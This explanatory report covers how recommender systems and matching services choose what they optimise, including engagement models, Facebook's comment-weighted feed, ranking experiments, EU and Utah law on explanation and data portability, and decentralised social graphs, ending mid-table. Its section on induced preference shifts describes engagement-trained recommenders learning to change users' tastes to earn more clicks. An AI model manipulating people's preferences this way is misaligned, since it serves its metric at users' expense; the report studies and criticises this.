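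posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts the user wanted, and the second covers the extra posts, which take up the user's time without benefiting them.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that the user wants ten posts on average.

| Chance that a post hooks the user | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
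| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

If posts become any harder to resist, the user's considered side expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user stays away altogether. The company would see use climb steadily and then fall to zero.

Now suppose the company makes its posts more interesting instead, raising q to 0.95, and none of them hooks the impulsive side. The user again views 20 posts, but the net benefit is 20 instead of zero. The company cannot tell from the length of the visit which change it has made.

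According to Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement can sometimes be a useful guide to what benefits users. If the posts that hook people are also more valuable to them, benefit can rise with use up to a point and then fall. The paper has no data on how often real services pass that point.

In this model, the user's considered side decides whether to visit, so return visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions. Milli and colleagues cite a recommender that learns from return visits for a similar reason. A dating app cannot rely on return visits, because users who have found a partner stop coming back, as dissatisfied users do.

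### Changing what people want

AI safety researchers also worry that it might be easier for software to change people's tastes than to satisfy them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) set out the problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A short-sighted recommender picks whatever the user is most likely to want now. Some companies, including YouTube and Meta, have worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and can reward it for engagement over a long period.

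Suppose a woman clicks on half of the gardening videos she sees and 40 per cent of the football videos, but after seeing ten football videos she gets a taste for them and clicks on 70 per cent. A system that considers only the next click always shows her gardening and gets 10 clicks from 20 videos. A system that shows her only football gets 4 clicks from the first ten videos and 7 from the next ten, or 11 in total, and its lead grows from there. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because a click counts the same whether the software found a taste or created it.

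Carroll and colleagues propose predicting, before a new system launches, how people's tastes would develop under it and under random recommendations. The method then penalises the system for choosing items that people would value much less without its influence. After the ten football videos, for instance, the woman values football at 0.7 instead of 0.4, so each further football video counts 0.3 against the system.

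In a simulation, the system trained on long-term engagement pushed users' tastes towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did so less. The penalty reduced this drift while still producing engagement. But the simulated users' tastes followed a formula the researchers had chosen, and the paper says nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform, which ran a campaign showing randomly chosen users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. During the campaign week, these users' late-night activity rose by 14.75 per cent and their total activity by 2.18 per cent. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the clips stopped.

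Luo and colleagues think the software had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. On their account, when those people watched the bedtime clips, the software detected this existing interest and showed them more celebrity videos. The experiment is good evidence that a recommender can make a wellbeing campaign backfire, but not that recommenders learn to change what people want.

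### A service its users would pay to close

Deleting an app to stop scrolling too much helps a student less when all their friends stay on it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) report experiments from summer 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and then how they would value a shutdown for all participating students at their university, including themselves. The answers could determine real payments, which gave students a reason to be honest.

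| Average answer among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when the other participants have also been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone taking part to quit | $24 | $6 |

In all, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay for the shutdown.

These answers are consistent. Suppose a student values a world without Instagram at $0, being on it with her friends at −$10, and being the only one off it at −$60. She would need $50 to quit alone, but would pay $10 to make Instagram disappear for everyone. A company that looked only at the $50 would conclude that she benefits from Instagram by that amount. Unlike the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, she could have no trouble controlling herself.

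The students put a clearly positive value on map apps even when everyone would lose them, so they were not simply hostile to technology. But only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the shutdown study, and those who agreed may have disliked the apps more than other students do. The measured size of the trap also depends on the question asked. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when asked directly, 57 per cent of Instagram users but only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app.

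Dating apps could create a similar trap. If people stop introducing their single friends because everyone is on an app, someone who quits while others stay may meet nobody. A user might therefore rate the app highly and still wish that her town had never adopted it. To detect this, a company would have to ask users not only whether the app is useful but also whether they would prefer that nobody nearby used it.

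### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-known attempt to replace a crude engagement target began in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour posts that led to conversations between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for wellbeing, while passively reading and watching may not be. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

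The company still needed something to count, and according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, its new formula gave a post one point for a like, five for a simple reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. At those rates, a holiday photo with 100 likes and one substantial comment would score 130, while a political post with 20 likes and ten substantial, angry comments would score 320.

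Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it did well under the new system. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Facebook replied, fairly, that a change in ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, and the documents do not measure how much the formula contributed. They also suggest that wellbeing was not the company's only motive, since it had been worried about a decline in comments and reshares. In 2020 Facebook stopped giving any weight to the angry-face reaction.

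Comments were a reasonable sign of a meaningful exchange until Facebook started rewarding them. That gave people who wanted an audience a reason to provoke comments.

### Asking people what they want to see

A platform could ask users what they want instead of guessing from their behaviour. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated every tweet without knowing which list it came from.

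The tweets chosen by the algorithm were angrier and more partisan than those in the chronological list, and they made users feel worse about their political opponents. Users still slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological list.

The researchers then built a third list from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of about 20. It contained less anger and less hostility between parties. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's opponents, while hostility towards those opponents stayed at about the same level. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side.

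Nobody used this third list as a feed, and it was drawn from only 20 tweets, which may have included few civil ones from the other party. A real platform would also have to predict most of the answers, because few people will rate every post they see.

### Approval across divides

Another approach is to favour posts that people on opposing sides both like. Suppose 95 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans approve of one post, while 55 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans approve of another. If there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the first post has the higher average approval, 60 per cent against 52.5. Ranking by the lower of each post's two figures puts the second post ahead, by 50 to 25. X uses the same basic idea in Community Notes, its system for adding users' corrections to posts.

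Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this and four other methods in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that could rearrange their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the five methods or to the platforms' usual rankings. Three of the methods came from a competition among researchers.

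The table compares each method with the usual rankings. Polarisation means how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The units are standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. A change of 0.04 is very small. "Experiences" combines answers about whether people had made meaningful connections, learned something useful or seen harmful things on the platforms.

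| Method | Polarisation | Experiences | Daily minutes on Facebook | Daily minutes on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Raise constructive posts and lower toxic ones | Down 0.042 | No clear change | Down 0.37 | Up 0.48 |
| Add posts that defy political stereotypes | No clear change | Worse by 0.064 | Down 0.46 | Up 0.36 |
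| Add posts that both parties would value | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Down 0.51 |
| Add news from reliable sources | Down 0.044 | Worse by 0.068 | Down 0.38 | No clear change |

None of the methods improved wellbeing, which the researchers measured by asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm or rested. Ranking posts by approval from both parties had no clear effect on polarisation either. An AI model estimated what each party would think of a post, and the researchers had not systematically checked its estimates, so ranking by real people's votes might work better.

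Together, the five methods narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect on the researchers' broader measure of polarisation was significant, but this was one of ten outcomes they had planned to examine, which makes a chance result more likely. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier ten-day trial on X that found a similar reduction of 2.1 points, but also several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no effect on polarisation.

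The trial may understate what a platform could achieve. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. It also changed what participants saw but not what other people posted. If a platform ranked everyone's feed this way, politicians and publishers would have a reason to write differently, much as they did after 2018.

The results for X suggest that a company could reduce polarisation and increase use with the same method, which is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to adopt such methods. People spent an average of about three minutes a day on X in a desktop browser, so an extra half-minute is a sizeable gain. However, the extra time is not evidence that users benefited, for the reason Kleinberg and colleagues give.

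### From feeds to introductions

Almost all of this evidence concerns posts, whereas a match on a dating site requires interest from both people. The researchers' extension could improve one person's feed without affecting the other participants. A similar extension for a dating site could reorder the profiles a woman sees, but it couldn't move her up anyone else's list. If it directed her to someone popular, another user might miss out on a reply.

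Couples may also need months to find out whether they suit each other, whereas a reader can judge a post in seconds. In the speed-dating research, people's answers to more than 100 questions could not predict which particular people they would want. Stated preferences are therefore a weaker guide to people than to posts, at least before a first meeting, and a dating app would learn more by asking users after the date.

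Milli and colleagues found a side effect that probably applies to dating apps too. When they showed people more of the tweets they wanted, those people saw fewer tweets from their political opponents. A dating app that did the same might show its users fewer people of another ethnicity or level of education. Its users could be more satisfied while their city became more divided, and an average of individual satisfaction scores would not measure the division.

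The closest thing to a wellbeing trial in matching is the research on public job boards, which tracked whether people found work instead of counting clicks. In Sweden, the software was still trained on clicks, but the researchers judged it by whether people got jobs. Any company could likewise train its software on one measure and judge it by another.

### What a matching service could count

A matching service could ask people how things turned out some months after they leave. It could count relationships that last a year, or jobs that people still hold after six months. These measures are closer to what users want than counts of swipes or applications, but a company that earned bonuses or good publicity from them could improve each one without helping anybody.

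| Measure | How a company could raise it without helping users |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction in a follow-up survey | Send the survey just after a good date, or make it hard for unhappy users to find |
| Relationships formed | Attract people who would soon have found a partner anyway, and push couples to declare themselves early |
| Jobs kept for six months | Favour applicants with steady work histories, and stop showing better vacancies to people who have just started a job |

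Surveys can mislead even when the company is honest. Suppose 100 people leave a dating app, 30 of them because they met someone. If 20 of those 30 answer the survey but only 14 of the other 70 do, the app appears to have succeeded with 59 per cent of them, when the true figure is 30 per cent. Paying people to reply would narrow the gap, as would trying repeatedly to reach a small random sample instead of emailing everybody once.

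Counting successes also rewards a service for choosing easy cases. Suppose one job board serves 100 experienced accountants, and 80 of them are in work six months later, but 75 would have been in work without it. Another serves 100 people who have been out of work for years, and 40 of them find and keep jobs, but only 20 would have done so without help. The first board has twice the success rate, even though it put only 5 extra people in work and the second put 20.

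Measuring a service's effect requires comparing its users with similar people who did not get the same recommendations, as the Swedish trial did. For dating apps, that again means comparing whole cities. It would also help if an outside body collected the answers and the company did not train its software on them. Facebook's comments became a worse measure once they determined what people saw, and the same could happen to "still together after a year" if an app learned to favour couples who are slow to break up over couples who are happy.

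### Who decides what is good for users?

Many people will object that a company has no business judging what is good for them. Adults are entitled to swipe until two in the morning if they want to. A dating app that hid charming but unreliable men from a woman for her own good would be insufferable, and it would be unfair to the men, who could not contest the decision.

But a platform has to rank people or posts by something, and ranking by engagement also involves a judgment about users, because it treats whatever they do on impulse as what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues instead treat the preferences people form on reflection as the real ones. That is not always right either, since a man may tell an app that he wants a partner who loves opera but be happiest with someone who dislikes it.

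The objection is weakest when a service asks people what they are looking for, later asks whether they found it, and lets them change their answer. A tool described in *The Ranking Effect* (2025) goes further by letting people re-rank their own feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. The objection is stronger against a service that tries to improve its users for the sake of society. Adding reliable news made people in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge slightly less hostile to the other party, but they also reported slightly worse experiences. They had agreed to take part in a study, but a company that made the same change for all its users should at least tell them and let them switch it off.

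People cannot escape a collective trap individually, because when one student deactivates her account, her friends still have theirs. Shutting an app down across a campus would override the students who want to keep it, and 54 per cent of the Instagram users in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment would not pay for a shutdown. The researchers see a stronger case for restricting the features that make people afraid of being left out, which would make it easier to leave without forcing anyone off the app.

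## What does the law let people see, refuse and take with them?

A user who distrusts a platform might want to see how its software works, refuse to let it rank her, or leave and take her contacts with her. European law gives people some right to do all three, while Utah has passed a law that concentrates on leaving. Some of these rights reveal or change a platform's objective, while others only make it easier to leave.

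### The right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. If the company uses software alone to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, it must also give that person "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what that phrase means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The firm that made the assessment told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the information it sent suggested her credit was good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the firm should disclose its formula, the value it gave to each fact, and a year of scores calculated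 by the same rule.

The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the woman to understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, because most people couldn't follow it. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company says an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must show those secrets to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

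Suppose a recruitment site automatically rejects anyone who scores below 50. It tells an applicant that she scored 44 and would have scored 53 with two more years of experience. If the site has her dates wrong, she can now prove it. But she still doesn't know what the score predicts. More experience could raise her score whether the software was trained to find people who do the job well or people whose profiles employers click on. A court might decide that what the software predicts is one of the "principles" a company must explain, but the judgment does not settle that.

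The right to an explanation also covers only some decisions. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example, so the automatic rejection of a job application may well qualify. It is less clear whether the right applies when a dating app ranks someone fortieth in a stranger's list, because one low ranking has little effect on that person, although a year of them might matter.

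Drivers have had some success with these rights. Six Uber drivers asked the company for their data and for information on how its systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and explain certain automated systems, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026).

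### What platforms must publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must also explain why some parameters matter more than others. Dating apps that anyone can join should generally count as online platforms.

A parameter is usually an input, such as distance or recent activity. Tinder and Hinge already list their inputs without revealing the objective their rankings maximise. The Act requires companies to disclose the "most significant" criteria, which could include the objective, but a company can describe its inputs at length and its objective only in general terms.

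Under the Act, the European Commission can also order platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including LinkedIn, Facebook, X and Amazon's shop, to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems. In January 2025, it asked X for internal documents on its recommender and recent changes to it. Officials can use this power to find out a system's objective directly, but users may never see the answers.

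Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request these platforms' internal data. The Commission's detailed rules mention data on recommendations and the results of product tests. Test results could be especially revealing, because the measure a company uses to choose between two rankings is its objective in practice, even if it states a different one in public.

However, the research must concern "systemic" risks, such as harm to fundamental rights, elections or children. A study of whether LinkedIn shows fewer good jobs to women would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a study of whether LinkedIn prolongs job searches would. Companies can also ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets. Dating apps have so far been too small to fall under these rules, so researchers cannot use the rules to find out whether an app ranks people to keep users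 subscribed.

The Commission has begun to enforce the Act. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### What an outside audit can infer

Auditors without access to internal records have to work out what a system is doing from its results. This is difficult because different objectives often lead to the same ranking. Suppose a dating app has made these estimates about four people it could show a user.

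| Candidate | Chance of a match | Expected extra days on the app |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | 0.6 | 6 |
| Dev | 0.5 | 2 |
| Bo | 0.3 | 4 |
| Cal | 0.1 | 1 |

Dev suits the user so well that a match would probably lead them both to leave the app. An app that maximises matches ranks him second, and one that maximises days of use ranks him third, so an auditor can tell from his position which goal the app has. Without Dev, the app would rank the others Alex, Bo, Cal under either goal, and the auditor would learn nothing from the order.

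But the auditor sees only the list. If Dev comes third, the app may have ranked him there to keep the user from leaving, or because it underestimated his chance of a match. To tell which, the auditor would need the app's own estimates.

Audits are better at testing whether one particular feature affects the results. Researchers did this by buying pairs of job adverts on Facebook and comparing who saw them. A similar test on a dating app could use two sets of profiles that differ only in whether they have a paid subscription. If the profiles with subscriptions appeared higher in people's lists, payment would evidently affect the ranking. The company might reply that subscribers are more likely to answer messages, so the auditor would have to answer messages equally often from both sets.

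Such tests are harder to run on a dating app than in an advertising system. Fake profiles waste the time of people hoping to meet someone, and an auditor can see where a profile appears only by recruiting the people who are shown it. Auditors can avoid fake profiles by pooling volunteers' own records, as the study of British Uber drivers did. Those records showed what happened to drivers' pay but could not show what Uber's software was set to maximise.

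### New rights for platform workers

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps more specific rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

The directive entitles workers to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must disclose the main parameters behind automated decisions and their relative importance. The directive also covers decisions that software only supports, so a company can't avoid it by having an employee approve every automated recommendation, as it might try to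 do under the GDPR.

The directive applies to platforms that organise people's work. A job board that only displays vacancies falls outside it.

Even workers who are covered may find it hard to challenge a ranking. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on sites such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who stay available for months while invitations from clients dwindle. Wang asks whether workers and regulators will see harmful decisions clearly enough to contest them. A suspended freelancer knows something has happened and can demand a reason, but one whose profile slips from third to sixtieth in search results gets no notice and may think business is slow.

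Most governments missed the deadline. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws, and about half of the other 24 countries were still debating theirs. Two days later, Stawiska (2026) counted four countries in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Unions told Stawiska's outlet, EUobserver, that some other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. Until national laws are in place, most platform workers will rely mainly on the GDPR.

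### Refusing to be ranked

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not profile users, meaning that it does not use personal data to predict their interests or behaviour. On a social network, this might be a feed that shows the latest posts first. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier for Dutch users to find on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop the apps from switching back to the profiled feed. Meta said it would appeal.

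This option limits the data a system can use but does not necessarily change its objective. The shop that featured the more expensive kettle because the seller also paid for warehousing could do so without knowing anything about the buyer. Sorting by date or distance removes the company's objective from the ranking, but the Act doesn't require the alternative to be that simple.

Refusal is also less effective when people are choosing each other. If a woman turns off profiling on a professional network, the network stops using her record to choose whom she sees, but it can still use her record to decide how often she appears in other members' personalised lists. The GDPR gives her a separate right to object to some uses of her data. A company can override her objection if it has compelling reasons, and the right does not cover data it needs to fulfil its contract with her.

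The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone. A company may make such a decision about someone only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement, give their side and contest the result. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that the score itself can count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, if a European employer nearly always rejects applicants whom software rates "low", the rating may itself count as the decision.

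Four Uber drivers used these rules to challenge the closure of their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. Turki reports that, for three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement. The company had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

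A human reviewer can correct a mistake, such as a faulty location signal being treated as fraud. But the reviewer works for the company and applies its policies. If the company wants to remove drivers who turn down too many trips, the reviewer will confirm that a driver did so and leave the policy unchanged.

### Proposals to narrow these rights

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would let companies refuse a person's request for their data, or charge for it, if the person "abuses" the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the company would still have to show that the request was unfounded or excessive, but the proposal would make this easier.

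Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed amendments to four past cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that workers would have found it harder to win, because the companies could have objected that the workers were gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The institute represents one side of such disputes, and courts might read "abuse" narrowly. Still, the study of Uber drivers' pay could have met a similar objection, because it relied on requests made by a group that campaigns for gig workers.

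Another amendment would let a company use automated decisions where they are necessary for a contract, even if a person could make the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says this would turn a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise between member states dropped the proposed changes to the structure of these rules.

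White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. The European Parliament still had to agree its own before negotiations on a final text could begin.

### Utah's Digital Choice Act

The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), in force since 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to give users a portable copy of their data and to let them share it with other services. The data include what the Act calls the user's social graph, which covers their connections, posts, comments and reactions, along with other people's public responses to them.

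Companies must share the data through an open protocol, a public technical standard that anyone can use without paying licence or patent fees. The Act does not specify one. The Ash Center's *Utah Digital Choice Act*, a Harvard explainer, lists several candidates, including ActivityPub, which Mastodon and Threads use, and the AT Protocol, which Bluesky uses. It also lists DSNP, developed by Project Liberty, which advised the bill's sponsors on technical solutions.

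The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) change the Act from 1 July 2027.

| | Since 1 July 2026 | From 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's public responses to a user's posts | Part of the user's social graph | No longer listed as part of it |
| Consent | Users must consent before a company shares their data | The same, and the Act now states that this includes data shared as part of someone else's graph |
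| What a user can share | A common set of data | All of it or a chosen part |
| How companies share data | "Synchronous" sharing | Continuous sharing in real time, with an exemption for temporary faults |
| What other services can do under the open protocol | Read, add to and synchronise the data | Read the data |
| Time limit for providing a copy | None in the Act | Five business days |
| Duty to accept data from other services | Not stated | Expressly none |

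The last row matters most to someone who wants to leave a network without losing touch with her friends. Suppose Nina moves from a large network to a small one. The large network must send her data to the small one if she asks, but it does not have to accept the posts she writes there, so friends who stay behind may never see them. *Why Utah's Digital Choice Act Will Reshape Social Media in America* (2025), by Neylan McBaine of Project Liberty, compared the Act to email before the legislature added this clause. Email would be much less useful if large providers could send messages to small ones but refuse the replies.

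A reasonable argument for the clause is that a small service may not want to take in huge amounts of data from elsewhere, including spam. But the legislature could have exempted only small companies.

The Act defines a "user" as someone located in Utah, and the social graph covers connections with "other users". Read literally, the Act would not let Nina take her connection to her sister in Nevada. A company might find it easier to treat everyone alike, but the Act does not clearly require it to.

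Neither version requires companies to reveal or change what their ranking systems aim for. Companies also do not have to share the systems themselves or the conclusions they have drawn about a user. Nina could take the list of people she follows, but not the network's estimate of which posts keep her scrolling. The Act might still affect what companies aim for, because a network has more reason to please users who can leave easily. That depends on whether people use the new right and whether their friends agree to be included.

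Some legislators wanted to scrap the law before it took effect. On 3 March 2026, John D. Johnson proposed a substitute version of the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* that would have repealed the whole Act that May. The legislature passed the amendments without the repeal.

### Does the Act cover a dating app or a job board?

The Act doesn't mention dating apps or job boards. It excludes email, cloud storage and document sharing, and otherwise applies to any public website or app that meets all the tests below. The answers are based on a plain reading of the text, and a court might disagree.

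| Test | Dating app | Job board | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shows content from account holders | Yes | Usually, since employers post the vacancies | Yes |
| Lets people create a profile visible to the public or to users they choose | Arguable | Sometimes | Yes |
| Connects people so that they can interact socially | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Lets people post content that other users can see | Yes | Mainly employers | Yes |
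| Gives people a list of their connections (from July 2027) | Probably, as a list of matches | No | Yes |

LinkedIn passes every test, but an ordinary job board probably does not. Dating apps are harder to classify. An app could argue that a profile is visible neither to the general public nor to a group the user has defined, because the app's software decides who sees it. A user could reply that anyone can join the app, and that she sets the age range and distance herself. Utah has a separate Online Dating Safety Act, so the legislature could have singled out dating services for exclusion from this law, but it did not.

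If the Act does apply, a dating app's users could take their photos, the likes they have given and a list of their matches. From 2027, each match would clearly have to agree before appearing in someone else's data. Users could not take private messages from other people. A rival app could in principle use a newcomer's past likes to infer her tastes, but 400 likes would be of very little use without any information about the people she liked.

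### Taking data elsewhere in Europe

The GDPR lets people take data they have provided to a company and, where technically feasible, have it sent directly to another. European regulators interpret this to include records of what people did on a service, but not the company's conclusions about them. A dating app's user could therefore take her likes but not the app's estimate of who will like her back. Transferring the data must not harm other people's rights, which limits how much information about her matches she can take.

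The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology companies to give users continuous, real-time access to their data on certain services. These include LinkedIn, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but no dating apps.

The Digital Markets Act also requires WhatsApp and Messenger to exchange messages with smaller services that ask to connect. Unlike Utah's law, which applies from 2027, this rule works in both directions, so someone on a small service can write to a friend on WhatsApp and get a reply. In November 2025, Meta announced that European WhatsApp users who turned the feature on could exchange messages with people on two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket. The rule does not cover social networks, although the Act required the Commission to consider extending it to them.

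Messaging is easier to connect across apps than matching, because the two people already know whom they want to talk to. If Hinge and Bumble had to exchange messages, a Hinge user could write to someone on Bumble, but she would first have to find them. For that, the apps would also have to exchange profiles, and each would still decide which of the other's members to show.

The Platform Work Directive lets workers take their ratings and reviews with them. A driver with 6,000 trips and an average of 4.9 stars could show this record to a rival company instead of starting again with no history, though the rival could ignore it.

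### Bills and fines in the United States

The ACCESS Act, a federal bill with similar aims to Utah's law, has come before Congress several times without passing, according to the Ash Center. McBaine wrote in April 2025 that at least half a dozen other states were interested in similar laws, though that doesn't mean they will pass them. Project Liberty was campaigning for such laws.

Utah's Division of Consumer Protection has been able to enforce the Digital Choice Act since 1 July 2026, but the legislature gave it no extra money for this. There appear to have been no fines or court cases under the Act in the first five months. The division can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation, and a court can also order the company to pay damages and hand over money it made by breaking the law. Anyone who disobeys an order faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation.

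The Act does not say how to count violations. If a network with 100,000 users in Utah never builds the required interface, the state could argue that the company has committed a separate violation for each user and seek $250 million. The company could argue that it has committed only one violation and owes $2,500.

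## Could people hold their own relationship graph and still find each other?

The law can make a company hand over a copy of someone's contacts, but the company still runs the service where those contacts meet. Several projects would instead keep the relationship graph outside any one company's control. People would hold the record of their own connections, and competing apps would read it.

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, started Solid, which gives each person a "pod", a personal data store that the user controls and that applications read only with permission. Project Liberty, founded by the American businessman Frank McCourt, develops DSNP, a set of technical rules for a social graph that many apps can share. Bluesky, a social network that resembles the old Twitter, runs on the AT Protocol, which lets users move their posts and connections from one hosting company to another. Under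 the First Person Project's proposal, people would sign digital statements about whom they know and keep them on their own devices.

Bluesky presents this as a way to change what social media aims for. In *2025 Transparency Report Overview*, a post on the company's blog, Rodericks (2026) accuses existing platforms of optimising for engagement over wellbeing and proposes replacing them with open protocols. One way to do this is the AT Protocol, which publishes every connection. Another is the First Person design, which keeps connections private until someone chooses to prove one.

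### From a follow to a chosen feed

Suppose Lena follows Omar on Bluesky. Her personal data server, the computer that hosts her account, adds a record of the follow to her files, according to the developers' paper *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024). The record contains Omar's permanent identifier, a string of characters that stays the same if he changes his username or host. Omar's files don't change.

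The server signs the update with a cryptographic key, so anyone can check that it came from Lena's account. A service called a relay collects updates from all the servers it knows about and passes them on in one continuous stream. Another service, called an App View, reads the stream, adds Lena to Omar's list of followers and puts his posts in her timeline. Omar's files alone cannot show who follows him, just as a web page cannot show which other pages link to it, so somebody has to read the whole network and build an index.

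Lena may prefer a feed made by someone else, such as one that shows bird photos liked by people she follows. Her app requests this feed from the App View. The App View forwards the request to the feed's operator, with signed proof that it comes from her, according to AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*. The operator can look up whom she follows because follows are public. It chooses the posts and returns a list of their addresses, and the App View adds the text and pictures before sending the feed to her phone.

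If Lena falls out with her host, she can copy her files to another host and link her identifier to the new address. She keeps her followers because their records contain her identifier, not her host's name. On Mastodon, an older decentralised network, she would need the cooperation of whoever runs her old server to keep her followers.

The system works this way because almost everything on it is public, including likes and blocks. A dating app built the same way would publish every like, including those that nobody returned. In August 2026, the developers released a test version of Spaces, an extension for data that only certain people and apps can read. AT Protocol's *The Atproto Spaces Alpha is Live* (2026) warns that Spaces does not encrypt the data, so any app with access can read it. A dating service could keep likes in a space, but its operator would still see them all, as Tinder does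 now.

### How Alice and Bob prove they know each other

The First Person design starts with two people who have met. Alice scans a code on Bob's phone at a conference, and he accepts her request to connect. Each phone creates a new identifier used only for this relationship, so nobody can compare Alice's identifiers to work out who else she knows. The phones exchange identifiers and open a private channel.

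Alice then signs a verifiable relationship credential, a digital statement that she knows Bob, and sends it to him. It might include where they met and when it expires. Bob signs one about Alice. The tie is complete only when both have signed, according to OpenVTC's *The Decentralized Trust Graph (DTG)*, which documents software for the system. The idea dates from a January 2025 paper by the Ayra Association, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *ToIP and DIF Announce Three New Working Groups*.

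Months later, Bob wants to join a working group that Carol runs. Carol knows Alice, so Bob shows her the credential Alice signed. But Alice used one identifier with Bob and another with Carol, so Carol's phone cannot link them to the same person. If Alice adds to both credentials an identifier that she uses throughout a community they all belong to, Carol's phone can match the two and check Alice's signature.

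Bob could reveal less by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. He could prove that he has a credential from another member of Carol's community without revealing who that member is. This might be enough to keep a bot out of a forum, but it would be less useful to a woman deciding whether to meet a stranger, because she would probably want to ask their mutual friend about him.

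### Comparing contacts in private

Before Bob can use Alice as a reference, he has to find out that Carol knows her. He and Carol could show each other all their contacts, but their friends might object. A technique called private set intersection lets them find the contacts they share without revealing the others.

Suppose Bob's contacts are Alice, Priya and Omar, and Carol's are Alice, Kofi and Lucy. A public rule turns each name into a number. Bob chooses 3 as his secret number and Carol chooses 7. To scramble a number, Bob raises it to the power of 3, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. Alice's number is 5, so he gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 24. Carol does the same with the power of 7.

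| Contact | Public number | After its owner scrambles it | After both scramble it |
|---|---|---|---|
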